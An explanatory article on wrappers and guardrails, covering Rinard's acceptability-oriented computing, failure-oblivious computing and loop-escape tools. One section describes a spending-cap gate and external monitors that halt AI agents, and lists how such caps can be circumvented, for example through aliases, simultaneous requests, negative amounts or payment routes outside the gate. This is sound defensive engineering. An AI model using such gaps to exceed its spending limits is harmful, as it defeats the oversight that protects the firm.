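# Wrappers and guardrails: building predictable systems around unpredictable components

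## What a wrapper is and what it is for

A wrapper is a separate mechanism that watches one part of a system and changes, blocks or replaces that part's inputs or outputs. The wrapped part, called the component, does the useful work, but its users cannot rely on it to behave correctly. The wrapper is meant to keep the system as a whole predictable anyway. Wrappers are usually called guardrails when the component is a learned one, such as a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce new text). Engineers have wrapped components ranging from an off-the-shelf boiler controller to an AI assistant that can spend money.

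### Why anyone uses an unreliable component

Designers wrap unreliable parts because reliable ones often don't exist at a price anyone will pay. *Wrapping the Future* (Anderson, Randell and Romanovsky) describes a designer with strong financial reasons to buy a ready-made component for a critical system and too little evidence to trust it. The component is available at once, and it is cheap because its maker spreads the cost over many buyers. But the buyer may know nothing about its inner workings or how it was developed, and a good record elsewhere is weak evidence if the conditions there were different. The manual may not help either. *Protective Wrapping of Off-the-Shelf Components* (van der Meulen, Riddle and colleagues, 2005) gives the hypothetical example of a boiler controller whose documentation is unclear about what happens when a sensor reports a negative pressure. A prudent designer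 has to assume that the controller might then do anything.

Even when developers have the code, they leave some known errors in place because changing a complex program is risky. Rinard points out in *Building Resilient Systems Using Acceptability-Oriented Computing* that the programmer may get the change wrong, and that other parts of the program may work only because the error is there.

Nobody can say in advance what a learned component will do. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines machine-learned rules inside an operating system, the software that shares out a computer's processor, memory and disks. On average, these rules beat hand-written ones at several tasks, such as predicting how long a disk will take to respond. But it is hard to work out why a model made a particular decision. Models are trained to get a good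 statistical score, which may not count every disastrous state as disastrous, and an update to the surrounding system can make the training data out of date. Language models have the same problems, and they also take open-ended text as input, which may come from people who want them to misbehave.

### Fault, error and failure

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish three things that people call a "bug" in everyday speech. A fault is the underlying cause, typically a defect in the component, such as a mistake in its code. An error is a wrong internal state, such as incorrect data in memory, that may lead to wrong service. A failure occurs when the service that users see from outside departs from correct service, for example when a wrong answer appears on the screen.

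A small program of Rinard's shows all three. It keeps a table of names and numbers, such as the names of machines and their network addresses. The fault is that when a user stores a name for the second time, the program marks the old entry as free space but leaves it in the table. Until that happens, the fault is dormant. Afterwards, the table contains an entry that is both free and in use, which is the error, but nobody outside can see anything wrong yet. The failure comes when the user deletes the name and then looks it up. The program should return 0, for "no such name", but it returns 2, a number that nobody stored. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never cause a failure. Here, the user might never look the name up again.

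A component's failure is a fault in the system around it, because the rest of the system now has a wrong number to work with. Most wrappers act at this point, after the component has failed, to keep the whole system from failing too. Rinard's wrapper records the smallest and largest numbers that users have stored, 10 and 12 in his example, and replaces any looked-up number outside that range with 0. It changes the 2 to 0, which happens to be the right answer. It would not have caught an 11, because 11 is within the range.

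A wrapper can also act earlier, by screening inputs to block a command that would trigger a dormant fault or, if it has access to the program's memory, by repairing an error before anyone notices. The fault remains until somebody changes the component.

### Observe, compare, respond

A wrapper repeatedly observes something about the component, compares what it observes with a property (a condition that ought to hold), and responds if the condition fails or is about to fail. The monitor is the part that makes the comparison and decides whether there is a violation.

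Saxena and colleagues tried the loop on LinnOS, a learned model that predicts whether a solid-state disk will handle a request quickly or slowly. When the model predicts a slow response, the system sends the request to another disk that holds a copy of the data. When the model is wrong, a request can end up waiting on a slow disk. The wrapper tracks the rate of these mistakes, checks it once a second, and switches the model off if the rate is above 5 per cent. The system then goes back to its ordinary behaviour. In their demonstration, the average delay fell after the model was switched off.

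The 5 per cent limit falls far short of defining correct behaviour, which is typical. Designers often lack an exact description of how a bought component behaves when it is working properly, so van der Meulen and colleagues expect them to act on patterns that only suggest a failure. The aim is to keep the component's behaviour within a range that does no unacceptable damage. A wrapper that reacts to more warning signs lets fewer unpredictable failures through, but it also interferes more often with a component that is working properly.

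Responses run from mild to drastic. A wrapper can log the event, repair a bad value, block an action, substitute a harmless one, hand over to a fallback (a simpler and better understood component) or shut everything down. Anderson and colleagues graded their responses by danger when they wrapped the controller of a simulated steam boiler:

- If the controller put out a missing or invalid signal, the wrapper reset the signal to a normal value and alerted the operator.
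- If most kinds of input looked wrong, the wrapper waited to see whether the trouble would pass, then raised an alarm and waited again, and shut the boiler down only if the trouble persisted.
- If the reading for steam pressure or for the water in the drum was missing or out of range, it shut the boiler down at once.

### Where a wrapper can sit

A wrapper at the input protects the component from its surroundings, and a wrapper at the output protects the surroundings from the component. When the boiler's sensor reports a negative pressure, the input wrapper that van der Meulen and colleagues describe can pass on a zero, or the last reading before the suspect one, to keep the controller in conditions its designer understands. The range filter on the table of names is an output wrapper. Both kinds can be added without opening up the component.

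Other wrappers work on the component's internal state. Certain commands make Rinard's table program link one of its lists into a loop, which the program then searches forever. A repair routine that runs before each command can find the loop and cut it. According to *Acceptability-Oriented Computing* (Rinard, 2003), working inside the component gives more control and usually takes simpler machinery than working outside it, but the developer has to understand more of the component and has more chances to break something.

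A wrapper can also monitor outcomes without tracking what caused them. Saxena and colleagues give the example of a rule that no task ready to run should wait more than 100 milliseconds for the processor. The rule applies whichever model or hand-written policy caused the delay.

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as e-mail, files or payments. The model can only request an action, and a separate program carries it out, so the tools are a convenient place to intervene. A gate is a wrapper between the model and that program that allows, blocks or replaces each proposed action before it takes effect. It works without the model's cooperation, as does the external monitor in *Agent Contracts* (2026), which after each action adds up what the agent has consumed and halts it if it has breached a limit.

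### A cap on payments

Suppose a small firm lets an AI assistant handle its suppliers' invoices. The assistant can propose payments, but only a gate has access to the bank account. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient, starting at zero, and applies one rule. If the total plus the proposed amount is $1,000 or less, the gate records the new total and makes the payment. Otherwise it refuses the payment and leaves the total unchanged.

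Here are four proposals, all for the same stationery supplier:

| Proposed payment | What it is for | Total if paid | Gate's decision | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | A genuine invoice for paper | $400 | Allow | $400 |
| $400 | The same invoice again | $800 | Allow | $800 |
| $300 | A genuine invoice for toner | $1,100 | Refuse | $800 |
| $200 | An invoice that does not exist | $1,000 | Allow | $1,000 |

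This is terrible as bookkeeping. The gate let through a duplicate payment and a made-up one, and the only payment it stopped was for a real debt. Only $400 of the $1,000 that left the account went toward something the firm owed.

But the total did not pass $1,000, and it could not have. It starts at zero, and the gate allows a payment only if the new total would be at or below the cap. A refused payment leaves the total unchanged, so no sequence of proposals can take it over the cap. This is true whatever the assistant proposes, so the bound stays the same if the firm installs a better or worse model, or if a thief takes over the conversation. In *APEX*, Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026) built a working prototype with the same kind of rule for a daily budget. It blocks a payment if the day's spending so far plus the new amount would exceed the budget.

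The gate needs its memory to catch violations that arise only from several actions together. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent with a limit of $100 per purchase and $250 per day. The agent makes three purchases of $90 in one day. Each passes the $100 check, but they total $270. A monitor that checks one purchase at a time cannot catch this, however accurate it is, because no single purchase breaks the daily limit.

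The proof does rest on assumptions about the gate and the payments that reach it, and a real system can break any of them:

- Every payment has to go through the gate. If the assistant also has the number of a company credit card, the cap does not cover what it spends there.
- The check has to come before the payment. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of cases in which AI agents overran their budgets, notes that controls which check only after a call has gone out let one overshooting call through per session.
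- Checking and recording have to happen as one step. Otherwise two requests for $600 that arrive together can each find a total of zero, and both go through. The payment protocol in *AESP* (2026) prevents this by reserving the amount during the check, with no other request in between.
- Amounts have to be positive. A "payment" of minus $500 would lower the total and make room for more.
- The gate has to know who the recipient is. Kurady and colleagues warn that aliases and multiple accounts defeat a total of this kind: a supplier with two accounts could collect $2,000.

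Even with all of this in order, the cap limits only what each recipient gets. Ten recipients can receive $10,000 between them, and if the assistant may add recipients freely, the firm's losses have no limit until someone also caps total payments.

A better rule would stop more of the bad payments. For example, the gate could require a matching invoice and refuse to pay the same one twice. *Sapien* (2026) offers a language for such rules, which can depend on what the agent has already done and seen. An agent handling a refund may send money only to someone who appears as a sender in the past week's transactions, and only in an amount that appears there. *Sapien* still holds that, in general, no set of rules allows only appropriate behaviour, because some questions depend on meaning, such as whether an e-mail fairly summarises a document. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, found the same gap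 in tests of a payment check that his own company makes. With the check in place, more than 25,000 test runs ended in a payment and none of the money went to a forbidden recipient, but he notes that a permitted payment may still be one that nobody was entitled to ask for.

### What the user gets in exchange

Anyone who installs a wrapper of this kind gives up on full correctness in return for a small guarantee that covers everything the component does. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the guarantee. A firm that could survive losing $1,000 per supplier, but not an empty account, benefits from the cap even though its invoices are a mess. Rinard calls such minimum conditions acceptability properties, and the region of behaviour that satisfies all of them the acceptability envelope.

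The guarantee depends on the wrapper working correctly, and a wrapper is software that can have faults of its own. Anderson and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep wrappers as simple as possible. The payment gate only does an addition and a comparison, so a careful reader can check it in a minute, which nobody can do for the assistant. A wrapper is sound if nothing that breaks the rule can get past it, and transparent if everything that obeys the rule gets through unchanged. The payment gate is both. The toner payment it refused did break the rule, so the problem in that case is with the rule, not the gate.

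Wrapping is one of several ways to build a dependable system out of undependable parts. Engineers can also run several versions of a component and compare their outputs, restart it when it goes wrong, isolate it, verify it before use, or retrain it if it learned its behaviour from data.

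## Acceptability-oriented computing and earlier software wrappers

In 2003 Rinard, a computer scientist at MIT, proposed that developers build entire systems around minimum conditions of this kind. He called this acceptability-oriented computing and recommended it instead of trying to write software without errors. Engineers had already added wrappers to particular products, including operating systems and telephone exchanges.

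### The case against perfect software

Rinard starts from two conflicting demands. Customers want programs to do more, which makes the programs more complex and errors harder to avoid. They also want programs to fail less, especially when software runs machinery and a failure can injure someone. Developers had mostly achieved reliability by keeping programs simple. Rinard called this "lack of ambition" and expected it to become less and less feasible.

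A program almost always has a range of acceptable behaviours, some better than others. A project that tries to remove every error spreads its effort over all faults, including those that don't matter. It will still miss some, and the finished program has no way to cope with them. Rinard argues that developers should identify the conditions users can't do without and put most of their effort there.

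The component still has to be fairly good. A wrapper can keep a hopeless program acceptable by replacing all its answers with a harmless default, but the result would not be useful. Rinard also says that if bug-finding tools and safer programming languages improved enough, the remaining errors might be too few to justify his method's extra machinery.

### The four activities

The observe, compare and respond loop covers only part of the method. Rinard lists four activities:

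- The designer identifies the acceptability properties. Each sets a minimum for one aspect of the program's behaviour, whereas a traditional specification describes everything the program should do. Properties may overlap, and some matter more than others.
- Developers write monitors that watch for a violation that is about to happen.
- They write enforcement code that keeps the program inside the envelope, or brings it back, while disturbing it as little as possible.
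- The wrapper logs each violation and what it did in response, so that maintainers can look for the underlying fault.

A wrapper's usefulness depends largely on which properties it enforces. Rinard warns in his shorter account of the method that if the properties are too strict, the wrapper may be so hard to build that it adds little. A wrapper that guaranteed the correct answer every time would have to compute that answer itself.

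Rinard considered having tools find the properties. A tool could analyse the program's code, but it would have to infer what the programmer intended. Properties that the code is certain to satisfy would be useless, because the program could never violate them. A tool could also observe the program running and enforce whatever patterns appear. With too few runs, the wrapper would forbid legitimate behaviour that didn't occur in them, and if the program misbehaved during those runs, the wrapper might enforce the misbehaviour as a rule.

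Developers can plan the properties from the start or add a wrapper later, when a particular error turns up. Rinard expected both, and he thought the method would be easy to adopt because a team can begin with one property in one part of an old system. Only the people who write the wrappers need to know the wrappers exist.

### Layers and responses

Rinard describes the finished system as a core surrounded by layers. The core is the ordinary program, which is meant to do everything the system should do. Layers near the core enforce elaborate properties that make the results more useful. Further out, the layers become simpler and cover less, and the outermost enforces only the properties the system cannot do without. Outer layers take priority over inner ones, which is sensible because developers are more likely to state and code a simple condition correctly.

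A layer can respond to a violation in two ways. A resilient response puts the system into an acceptable state from which it can keep running. A safe exit takes the system, and any equipment it controls, to a stable condition where it can wait to be fixed. Many programs already have a crude safe exit in the form of assertions, which are lines of code that halt the program if a condition is false. Rinard wanted designers to think harder about what should happen when an assertion fails. Halting is not a safe exit for software that is holding an aircraft steady, though it may be fine for a payroll program.

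He recommends safe exits where waiting for a repair is reasonable, or where continuing in a half-repaired state could do more harm than stopping. Resilient responses suit systems that nobody can reach to repair, systems in which one failed part would take down many healthy ones, and programs whose users can see at a glance whether a result is good enough, such as image-processing software. They are less suited to many numerical calculations, because a repaired program may produce a wrong number that looks plausible and satisfies every stated property. One system can use both kinds of response for different violations.

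### Black-box, gray-box and white-box wrappers

Rinard classifies wrappers by their level of access to the component. A black-box wrapper handles only inputs and outputs. A gray-box wrapper leaves the component's code unchanged but accesses the running program, for example to read or change its memory or intercept its internal calls. A white-box wrapper is checking code that the developer adds to the component itself.

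Reaching further into the program gives more control but increases the risk of breaking something. Much of the code in a black-box wrapper may go into intercepting data and passing it around. White-box code is usually shorter because it has direct access to everything it needs, but a fault in the surrounding program can interfere with the check.

Sometimes a developer has no choice but to wrap a program rather than modify it. The developer may have only the executable file, or changing the program may be illegal or require expensive recertification. If another organisation maintains the code, its next release will overwrite any local changes.

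### The name server, one filter at a time

Rinard demonstrates all this on the faulty table of names and numbers from the previous section. The program accepts three commands. `put x 10` stores the number 10 under the name x, `get x` looks it up, and `rem x` removes it. After each command, the program prints the relevant number, or 0 if it finds none.

The numbers might be the network addresses of a bank of printers, in one unbroken range. Rinard chooses two acceptability properties for this case. First, the program must keep running, because the software that sent a request may hang if it gets no reply. Second, every answer must be either 0 or a number between the smallest and largest that users have stored. Sending a job to the wrong printer in the bank may be tolerable, but sending it to an arbitrary address on the network is not.

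The first wrapper filters the program's input. The program reserves a fixed amount of memory for each name and never checks that the name fits, so a long name can spill over into neighbouring memory. This error, a buffer overrun, is a notorious security hole. Rinard's length filter counts the characters since the last space, and discards and logs any beyond the limit. He considered splitting long names or deleting them, but thought either would be more likely to make the program misread its input. For instance, if a filter deleted the name from `put x 10`, the program would treat 10 as the name.

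The length filter takes about ten lines of code, partly because it doesn't check whether a command is valid. But if two long names differ only after the cut, the filter makes them identical, so storing a number for one replaces the number for the other.

The range filter works on the output. It has to know whether a number has just gone into the table or come out of it, which the output alone doesn't show. Rinard therefore splits it in two. One half reads the incoming commands and passes their type to the other half, which updates the range after each `put` and checks the answers to `get` and `rem`. Here is the filter at work on the sequence that exposes the first fault:

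| Command | Program prints | Stored range | Filter prints |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| `put x 10` | 10 | 10 to 10 | 10 |
| `put y 11` | 11 | 10 to 11 | 11 |
| `rem y` | 11 | 10 to 11 | 11 |
| `put x 12` | 12 | 10 to 12 | 12 |
| `rem x` | 12 | 10 to 12 | 12 |
| `get x` | 2 | 10 to 12 | 0 |

The stray 2 comes from how the program tracks free space. Each entry has a field for its number, and when the entry becomes free, the program reuses that field to point to the next free entry. The program finds the leftover entry for x and reads the pointer as if it were a printer's address.

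Rinard points out that a designer could choose a replacement other than 0. If any printer will do, the filter could substitute the smallest or largest stored number so that the job still prints.

Another fault gets past the range filter:

| Command | Program prints | Correct answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| `put a 5` | 5 | 5 |
| `put c 6` | 6 | 6 |
| `rem a` | 5 | 5 |
| `get c` | 0 | 6 |

The program keeps its entries in lists, with the newest at the front. When it removes an entry, it also drops everything ahead of that entry in the same list, so removing `a` also loses `c`. The range filter lets the 0 through because 0 is always an acceptable answer. Forbidding 0 wouldn't help, since the program needs it for names that really are absent.

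The missing 6 is still in memory, because all the entries are stored in one array and the lists are only a quick way of finding them. Rinard therefore adds the property that `get` must not return 0 if the array contains the name. His lookup filter is a gray-box wrapper. When the program prints a 0, the filter uses an operating-system facility to attach to the running program, copies the array and searches it for the name. It finds c and replaces the 0 with 6. A black-box filter would have to keep its own record of every name and number, which would duplicate much of the program.

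Rinard puts the simpler range filter outside the lookup filter, and the order matters. In the earlier sequence, the array still contains the old entry for x, with the stray 2 in its number field. If the range filter acted first and changed the 2 to 0, the lookup filter would search the array, find x and put the 2 back. Because the range filter is outermost, it acts last, and the caller doesn't receive the 2.

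Both filters can work as designed and still deliver a wrong answer. Suppose the user removes c after removing a. The program has already lost c from its list, so it finds nothing to remove and leaves the entry in the array. A later `get c` should return 0, and without any wrapper it does. The lookup filter finds the leftover entry and changes the 0 to 6. The range filter accepts this because 6 is within the range.

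Acceptability properties only partly specify correct behavior, so every filter lets some wrong answers through. The range property guarantees that no print job goes to an address outside the stored range, but a program that always printed 0 would also satisfy it. The lookup property recovers some lost answers, but it relies on an array that a faulty program maintains. Adding properties can rule out more errors, but each new property requires more knowledge of the component and gives the designer another chance to make a mistake. It makes sense to start with errors the user could not tolerate.

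### Repair routines and paired flight controllers

Some large systems already worked partly in this way. Rinard counts IBM's MVS, a mainframe operating system, and the software of the 5ESS telephone exchange among the most reliable systems ever built. Both contained hand-written routines that periodically checked the system's data structures (the tables and lists in which a program keeps its data) and repaired any inconsistencies.

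MVS also lets programmers prepare for errors in their own programs. IBM's *Providing recovery* describes recovery routines that take over when an error would otherwise end a program, then fix the problem and return control. These routines run only after an error occurs, while a periodic inspection may find damaged data before any program tries to use it.

The 5ESS checked whether related pieces of data agreed and whether particular values were correct. Timers detected programs that had stopped making progress. Inspection routines, called audits, alternated with call handling and corrected any bad data they found. If the trouble continued, the exchange could escalate from repairs that affected no calls to restarting a single process and, as a last resort, reinitialising a whole module. This last step cleared every call in that module, but the other modules kept running.

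How much such routines helped is less clear. Rinard cites a textbook on transaction processing for a tenfold improvement in reliability. Iyer and Lee (1994), in *Software fault tolerance in computer operating systems*, measured running systems and found a smaller effect. Recovery routines almost doubled the fault tolerance of MVS, but when an error involved a critical system job, the whole system still had an almost 50 per cent chance of failing. The two figures may measure different things, but Iyer and Lee's measurements are the better guide to MVS, and they suggest that recovery was least effective for errors involving critical jobs.

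Rinard describes an aircraft with two flight-control systems, one conservative and well tested, the other newer and more sophisticated. The acceptability property required the newer system to keep the aircraft within the same flight envelope (the range of conditions in which it can safely fly) as the older one. This let the designers use the more advanced methods without trusting them completely. Rinard heard of the example from other researchers and does not identify the aircraft or report results, so it is evidence that designers used the idea, but not of how well it worked.

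He also finds the pattern in ordinary programming. Garbage collection, which automatically reclaims memory that a program no longer uses, ensures that all memory is either reachable by the program or free for reuse. A graphics package he knew of left out any triangle it had trouble drawing. Most viewers would presumably prefer a picture with a missing triangle to no picture.

### Wrapping bought software

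Around the same time, other researchers were wrapping components whose insides they could not change. van der Meulen and colleagues describe several projects from 1999 to 2003, which guarded against quite different things:

| Wrapped component | What the wrapper dealt with |
|---|---|
| Applications running on Windows NT | Error signals from the operating system that the application could not handle, which the wrapper turned into other signals or error codes |
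| Microkernels, the small cores of some operating systems | Inappropriate requests from other programs |
| Library routines, in a project called HEALERS | Input values that would make a routine fail, whether they came from accident or malice |
| Name servers, which look up internet addresses | Requests that nobody could verify |

Most of this work assumed that the designer could find out which messages would make the component fail, for example by feeding it bad values, but the buyer of an off-the-shelf component often can't. Van der Meulen and colleagues therefore ask the designer to write down their assumptions about the component, and then to work out what the wrapper must do given that those assumptions may be wrong.

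In their boiler example, the controller reads the pressure and temperature and adjusts the burner, but the designer can't count on it to handle negative readings. The specification therefore requires the wrapped controller to behave like the original if both readings are zero or above, and requires the burner to be off if either is negative. The designer still has to check that a boiler with this controller meets its own safety requirements.

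The less the designer assumes about the component, the more kinds of strange behaviour the wrapper has to handle. This extra work is worthwhile only if the strange behaviour is reasonably likely.

The wrapper can also check the controller's output and reset the controller if that output is clearly out of bounds. A reset wipes the controller's memory, so it helps only if fresh readings soon restore its correct internal state. After a suspicious reading, the wrapper can test whether the controller's next outputs are plausible and run a simpler version of the control program if they aren't. After a reset, it can start a timer and turn the burner off if normal control doesn't resume in time. It might even begin to act on warning signs it would normally ignore.

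Each of these additions gives the wrapper more ways to go wrong. Van der Meulen and colleagues expect that designers may often use only wrappers with no memory of earlier events. This restriction would rule out both the cap on payments and Rinard's range filter.

Like Rinard, they aim to keep a component within an envelope, but they add probabilities. A full set of requirements describes normal operation and one or more degraded modes, with a limit on how often the system may be in each. For example, the boiler could run on simplified control occasionally, but not every day. Rinard's properties define which behaviour is acceptable but don't limit how often the system may fall back on second-best answers. Under his range property, a name server that returns 0 all day is as acceptable as one that returns 0 once a year.

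Designers usually don't know how often a warning sign is a false alarm, so they can't be sure that a given wrapper improves the system. Van der Meulen and colleagues called for experiments to measure how many errors different wrappers catch and how often they intervene needlessly.

### Learned components in the 2003 proposal

Rinard's paper also briefly discusses components that nobody understands well, such as those built with machine learning and neural networks. These methods can efficiently provide functions that are hard to produce through ordinary programming, however much effort goes into it. But it may be impossible to work out when the resulting component will misbehave, how, or with what consequences.

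Rinard suggested that enforcement could remove much of this uncertainty. If wrappers limit what the system can do, as the payment cap does, a designer can reason about the worst outcome without understanding the component. But somebody has to express the unacceptable outcome as a condition a program can check. That was easy for a range of printer addresses, and he did not try it on a learned component.

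He described the approach as "largely untested" and said it was unclear how far it would succeed. His evidence was limited to the small name server, early trials of automatic data repair and systems that other people had built. He had no comparison between a project that used his method throughout and one that tried to remove errors in the usual way.

### How other researchers received it

Rinard presented the paper on 29 October 2003 in Onward!, a part of the OOPSLA programming conference set aside for new ideas. In his abstract in the conference programme, he said the approach would lower development costs, partly because projects could use less skilled programmers.

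Rinard (2025) recalls in *Research in Program Repair and Approximate Computing* that programming language researchers reacted very badly to the idea behind the work that followed, which was to let programs keep running after errors. They especially disliked using made-up values in place of missing ones. An anonymous reviewer called the idea "an abomination" that would "likely usher in a new dark age".

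Rinard attributes the resistance partly to a difference between developers and users. A developer wants a program to stop as close to the fault as possible, because that makes the fault easier to find. Users usually can't fix the fault and are often better off with a somewhat degraded service. He now thinks the nonstandard environment that his early techniques needed to run programs also discouraged people from adopting them.

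Opinion later became more favourable. In 2013 Onward! gave the paper its award for the most notable paper of 2003. According to the citation on the *Onward!* page of SIGPLAN, the programming-languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the paper led to "a still-expanding series of papers". The techniques Rinard lists on his project page include ways to escape from infinite loops and to alter unusual inputs to resemble those that a program already handles well. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT professor Martin Rinard receives 2025 SIGSOFT Outstanding Research Award*, the ACM's software-engineering group honoured him for program repair and for approximate computing, which gives up some accuracy for speed or lower energy use.

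The awards are good evidence of influence on research, but they don't show how many engineers design systems the way Rinard proposed. He believes that later developments have proved his outlook right. Many large systems now process requests separately and discard any that run into an error, so that the rest of the service can continue. That fits his preference for acceptable service over perfection, although he does not claim that their builders got the idea from him.

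## Repairing a faulty program and letting it run on

A wrapper can go as far as changing the state of a program that has just gone wrong and letting it continue. In the decade after his 2003 paper, Rinard and his colleagues at MIT built a series of tools that do this and tested them on ordinary software with real errors. The programs often kept running well enough to be useful. But a program that keeps running after an error may produce wrong answers, and many engineers think it should stop instead.

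### Failure-oblivious computing

Many programs written in C are vulnerable to buffer overruns like the one in Rinard's name server, because C doesn't stop a program from writing past the end of a block of memory. The stray data may crash the program or, if an attacker chose it, make the program run the attacker's code. Languages such as Java check every access and raise an error if it is out of bounds, which usually ends the program.

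Rinard, Cadar and colleagues, in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*, kept the check but changed what happens when it fails. They built a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, which adds the following steps to each memory access:

1. Look up the access in a table of the program's memory blocks. If it falls inside the intended block, let it go ahead.
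2. If the program is trying to write outside the block, discard the value. The neighbouring data stays intact.
3. If it is trying to read outside the block, make up a value and return that.
4. Carry on with the next instruction, and log the error if the developer has asked for a log.

The developer only has to recompile the program. The acceptability properties require that memory stays uncorrupted and that the program keeps running, but not that its answers are right.

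A bad choice of made-up values can make a program loop forever. Midnight Commander, a file manager, sometimes searches past the end of a block for a slash, and if the made-up values never include one, the search never ends. The compiler therefore returns a sequence that runs through all the small integers and eventually includes 47, the code for a slash. Zero and one appear most often in the sequence because programs read them most often.

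The e-mail reader Mutt shows how an invented result can lead back to normal behaviour. When Mutt converts a folder name from one text encoding to another, it reserves memory for about twice the length of the original name, but the converted name can be 7/3 as long. For a 30-byte name, Mutt reserves 61 bytes and may need about 70. If the writes that don't fit are discarded, Mutt is left with a shortened name and asks the mail server for a folder that does not exist. The server returns an error code, which Mutt was written to handle, and the user can go on reading mail in other folders.

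### The 2004 test

The researchers chose five widely used programs, each with a memory error that security websites had documented. They compiled each program with an ordinary compiler, with one that halts the program at the first memory error, and with their own. Then they gave all three builds an input that triggered the error.

The ordinary builds all corrupted their own memory. The halting builds were safe from attack but often useless. Pine, another e-mail reader, would not start if the mailbox contained a message with a certain kind of sender field. Restarting it didn't help, because the message was still there. Sendmail, which passes e-mail between computers, would not run at all, because it made a memory error every time it woke up to check for work.

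All five failure-oblivious builds kept working:

| Program | What triggered the error | What the failure-oblivious build did | Running time compared with the ordinary build |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Pine | A sender field with many special characters | Shortened the field in the message list, but showed it in full when the user opened the message | 1.3 to 8.1 times |
| Apache, a web server | An address that a rewriting rule split into more than ten parts | Served the right page, because it never needed the discarded data | 1.03 to 1.06 times |
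| Sendmail | A specially crafted e-mail address | Rejected the address as too long | 3.6 to 3.9 times |
| Midnight Commander | An archive with several links to other files | Showed the links as broken | 1.1 to 1.8 times |
| Mutt | A folder name that grew too long | Reported that the folder did not exist | 1.4 to 3.6 times |

The slowdown matters little for interactive programs such as Pine, whose worst case rose from 0.4 to 3.1 milliseconds, too small a change for a user to notice. Apache hardly slowed down, presumably because it spends most of its time on work outside the program, such as reading files. Sendmail's time to receive a small message rose from 16 to about 60 milliseconds, which could be a problem for a busy mail server.

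The researchers also used the programs themselves. Apache served their project's website for nine months, under periodic attack, without any complaints from visitors. When the researchers flooded it with malicious requests, it delivered 5.7 times as many ordinary pages as the halting build, which had to keep replacing stopped processes.

This is good evidence that letting a faulty program run on can work, but not good evidence of how often it does. The tests covered only five programs and one kind of error, and the people who built the tool decided what counted as acceptable.

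Rinard and colleagues also tried keeping the out-of-bounds data instead of throwing it away. With boundless memory blocks, the program stores each stray write in a separate table and returns the data if it later reads from the same place, which in effect gives every block unlimited size. This suits cases like Mutt's, where the program's only mistake is reserving too little space. The same five programs worked acceptably with this method.

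### Why servers tolerate it

A server reads a request, handles it and goes back for the next one. An error in one request usually has little effect on the others, a property that Rinard and colleagues call a short error propagation distance. Discarding a stray write protects the data that later requests need, though the current request may still come out wrong. The program then continues along its normal path and returns to read the next request.

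Errors travel much further in many numerical programs, which is another reason why running on suits them less well.

### How many errors a program can absorb

Rinard, Cadar and Nguyen (2005) deliberately added errors to programs in *Exploring the Acceptability Envelope* to find out how much error the programs could tolerate. They changed the conditions that end loops, so that a loop meant to handle ten items might handle nine or eleven. They also switched off the programs' own checks and made the programs keep running despite memory errors.

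The researchers found 330 loops to change in Pine. With errors introduced in all of them, Pine could show its main menu but could not send mail or open folders. They traced these failures to four of the errors and removed those four. The version with the other 326 passed a test of ordinary tasks, such as composing, reading and forwarding a message. However, dates were missing, stray characters appeared in most messages, and the up key would not move from the second message to the first. Rinard and colleagues concede that the stray characters might be unacceptable in longer messages.

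Four failures out of 330 understates the failure rate, because only 63 of the remaining errors ran during the test. Among errors that ran, the rate is closer to four in 67.

One of the four also shows that the choice of repair matters. In this study, an out-of-bounds access went to the first item of the block instead, so an extra pass through one loop overwrote the start of Pine's list of message fields. Pine lost the whole list and reported that the message had no recipients. The researchers believe that discarding the write would have made this error harmless.

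The researchers repeated the experiment on SurePlayer, a video player written in Java, this time putting errors only in loops that ran while it played their test video. Five of the 54 errors made the player useless. With the other 49, the video was jittery and full of visual flaws, but viewers could still make out three robots moving together and read the opening text.

All five fatal errors were in code that handles metadata, the information that marks where each part of the video begins and ends. Two of them made the player read one byte too many and lose its place in the file. Most of the harmless errors were in code that processes the images, where a mistake spoils part of a picture.

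Rinard (2012), in *Obtaining and Reasoning About Good Enough Software*, suggests that this contrast explains why programmers are wary of small errors. They remember the ones that brought down a whole system, which tend to be in the critical parts, and may not notice those in the forgiving parts.

### Getting out of an infinite loop

An infinite loop anywhere in a program keeps it from reaching the rest of its work. *Detecting and Escaping Infinite Loops with Jolt*, by Carbin, Misailovic and colleagues, presents a tool for users whose program has frozen. Jolt attaches to the program and records its state at the start of each pass through a loop. If two consecutive passes start from the same state, the loop is making no progress, and the user can have Jolt jump to the code after it.

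In tests on eight infinite loops in five small utilities, Jolt detected seven, each in under a second. The eighth loop changed the program's state on every pass, so Jolt could not recognise it. In two of the eight cases, escaping the loop gave the same output as the version the developers later fixed. In the others, the damage was limited to the piece of input that had caused the loop. Every escape gave more useful output than killing the program.

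Jolt works only on programs compiled with its markers, which slow them by up to 8.6 per cent even when nobody is using Jolt. Its successor, Bolt (Kling, Misailovic and colleagues, 2012), attaches to unmodified software without needing the source code and adds no overhead in ordinary use. Bolt saves the program's state before an escape, so it can go back and try another way out if the first works badly.

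Weimer, a researcher whom MIT News quoted, said Bolt was bound to jump to the wrong place occasionally, but he thought this was acceptable because the program would otherwise be stuck forever. That comparison is fair if the loop is infinite, but Bolt can also break off slow loops in programs that might have finished correctly if left alone. Another method that Rinard describes has the same weakness. It learns how many passes a loop normally makes and ends the loop when it runs far past that number.

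### Repairing data and inputs

Data structure repair looks for damage in the program's data, whatever caused it. The developer writes conditions the data must satisfy, and a tool changes the data until they hold. Rinard reports that his group used this technique to eliminate failures in several programs, including an air-traffic control system, a word processor and a multiplayer game.

The repaired data is consistent, but it may not be what a correct program would have produced. In the faulty table of names from the previous sections, one entry was both free and in use. Either marking it as free or putting it properly back in use would satisfy the condition, but only marking it as free matches what the user asked for. Rinard acknowledges that the error may have destroyed the information needed to choose the right repair.

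Input rectification changes an unusual input before it can cause a failure, so that it falls inside the program's comfort zone. This is the range of inputs the program can process without failing, usually because developers have tested it heavily there. Rinard's length filter was a simple, hand-written example. Later rectifiers learned what typical inputs look like from examples that the program had processed correctly.

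According to Rinard, the altered input often keeps most or all of its useful information, and the change can make an attack harmless. The drawback is that people with unusual but legitimate inputs have their data altered even if the program would have handled it properly.

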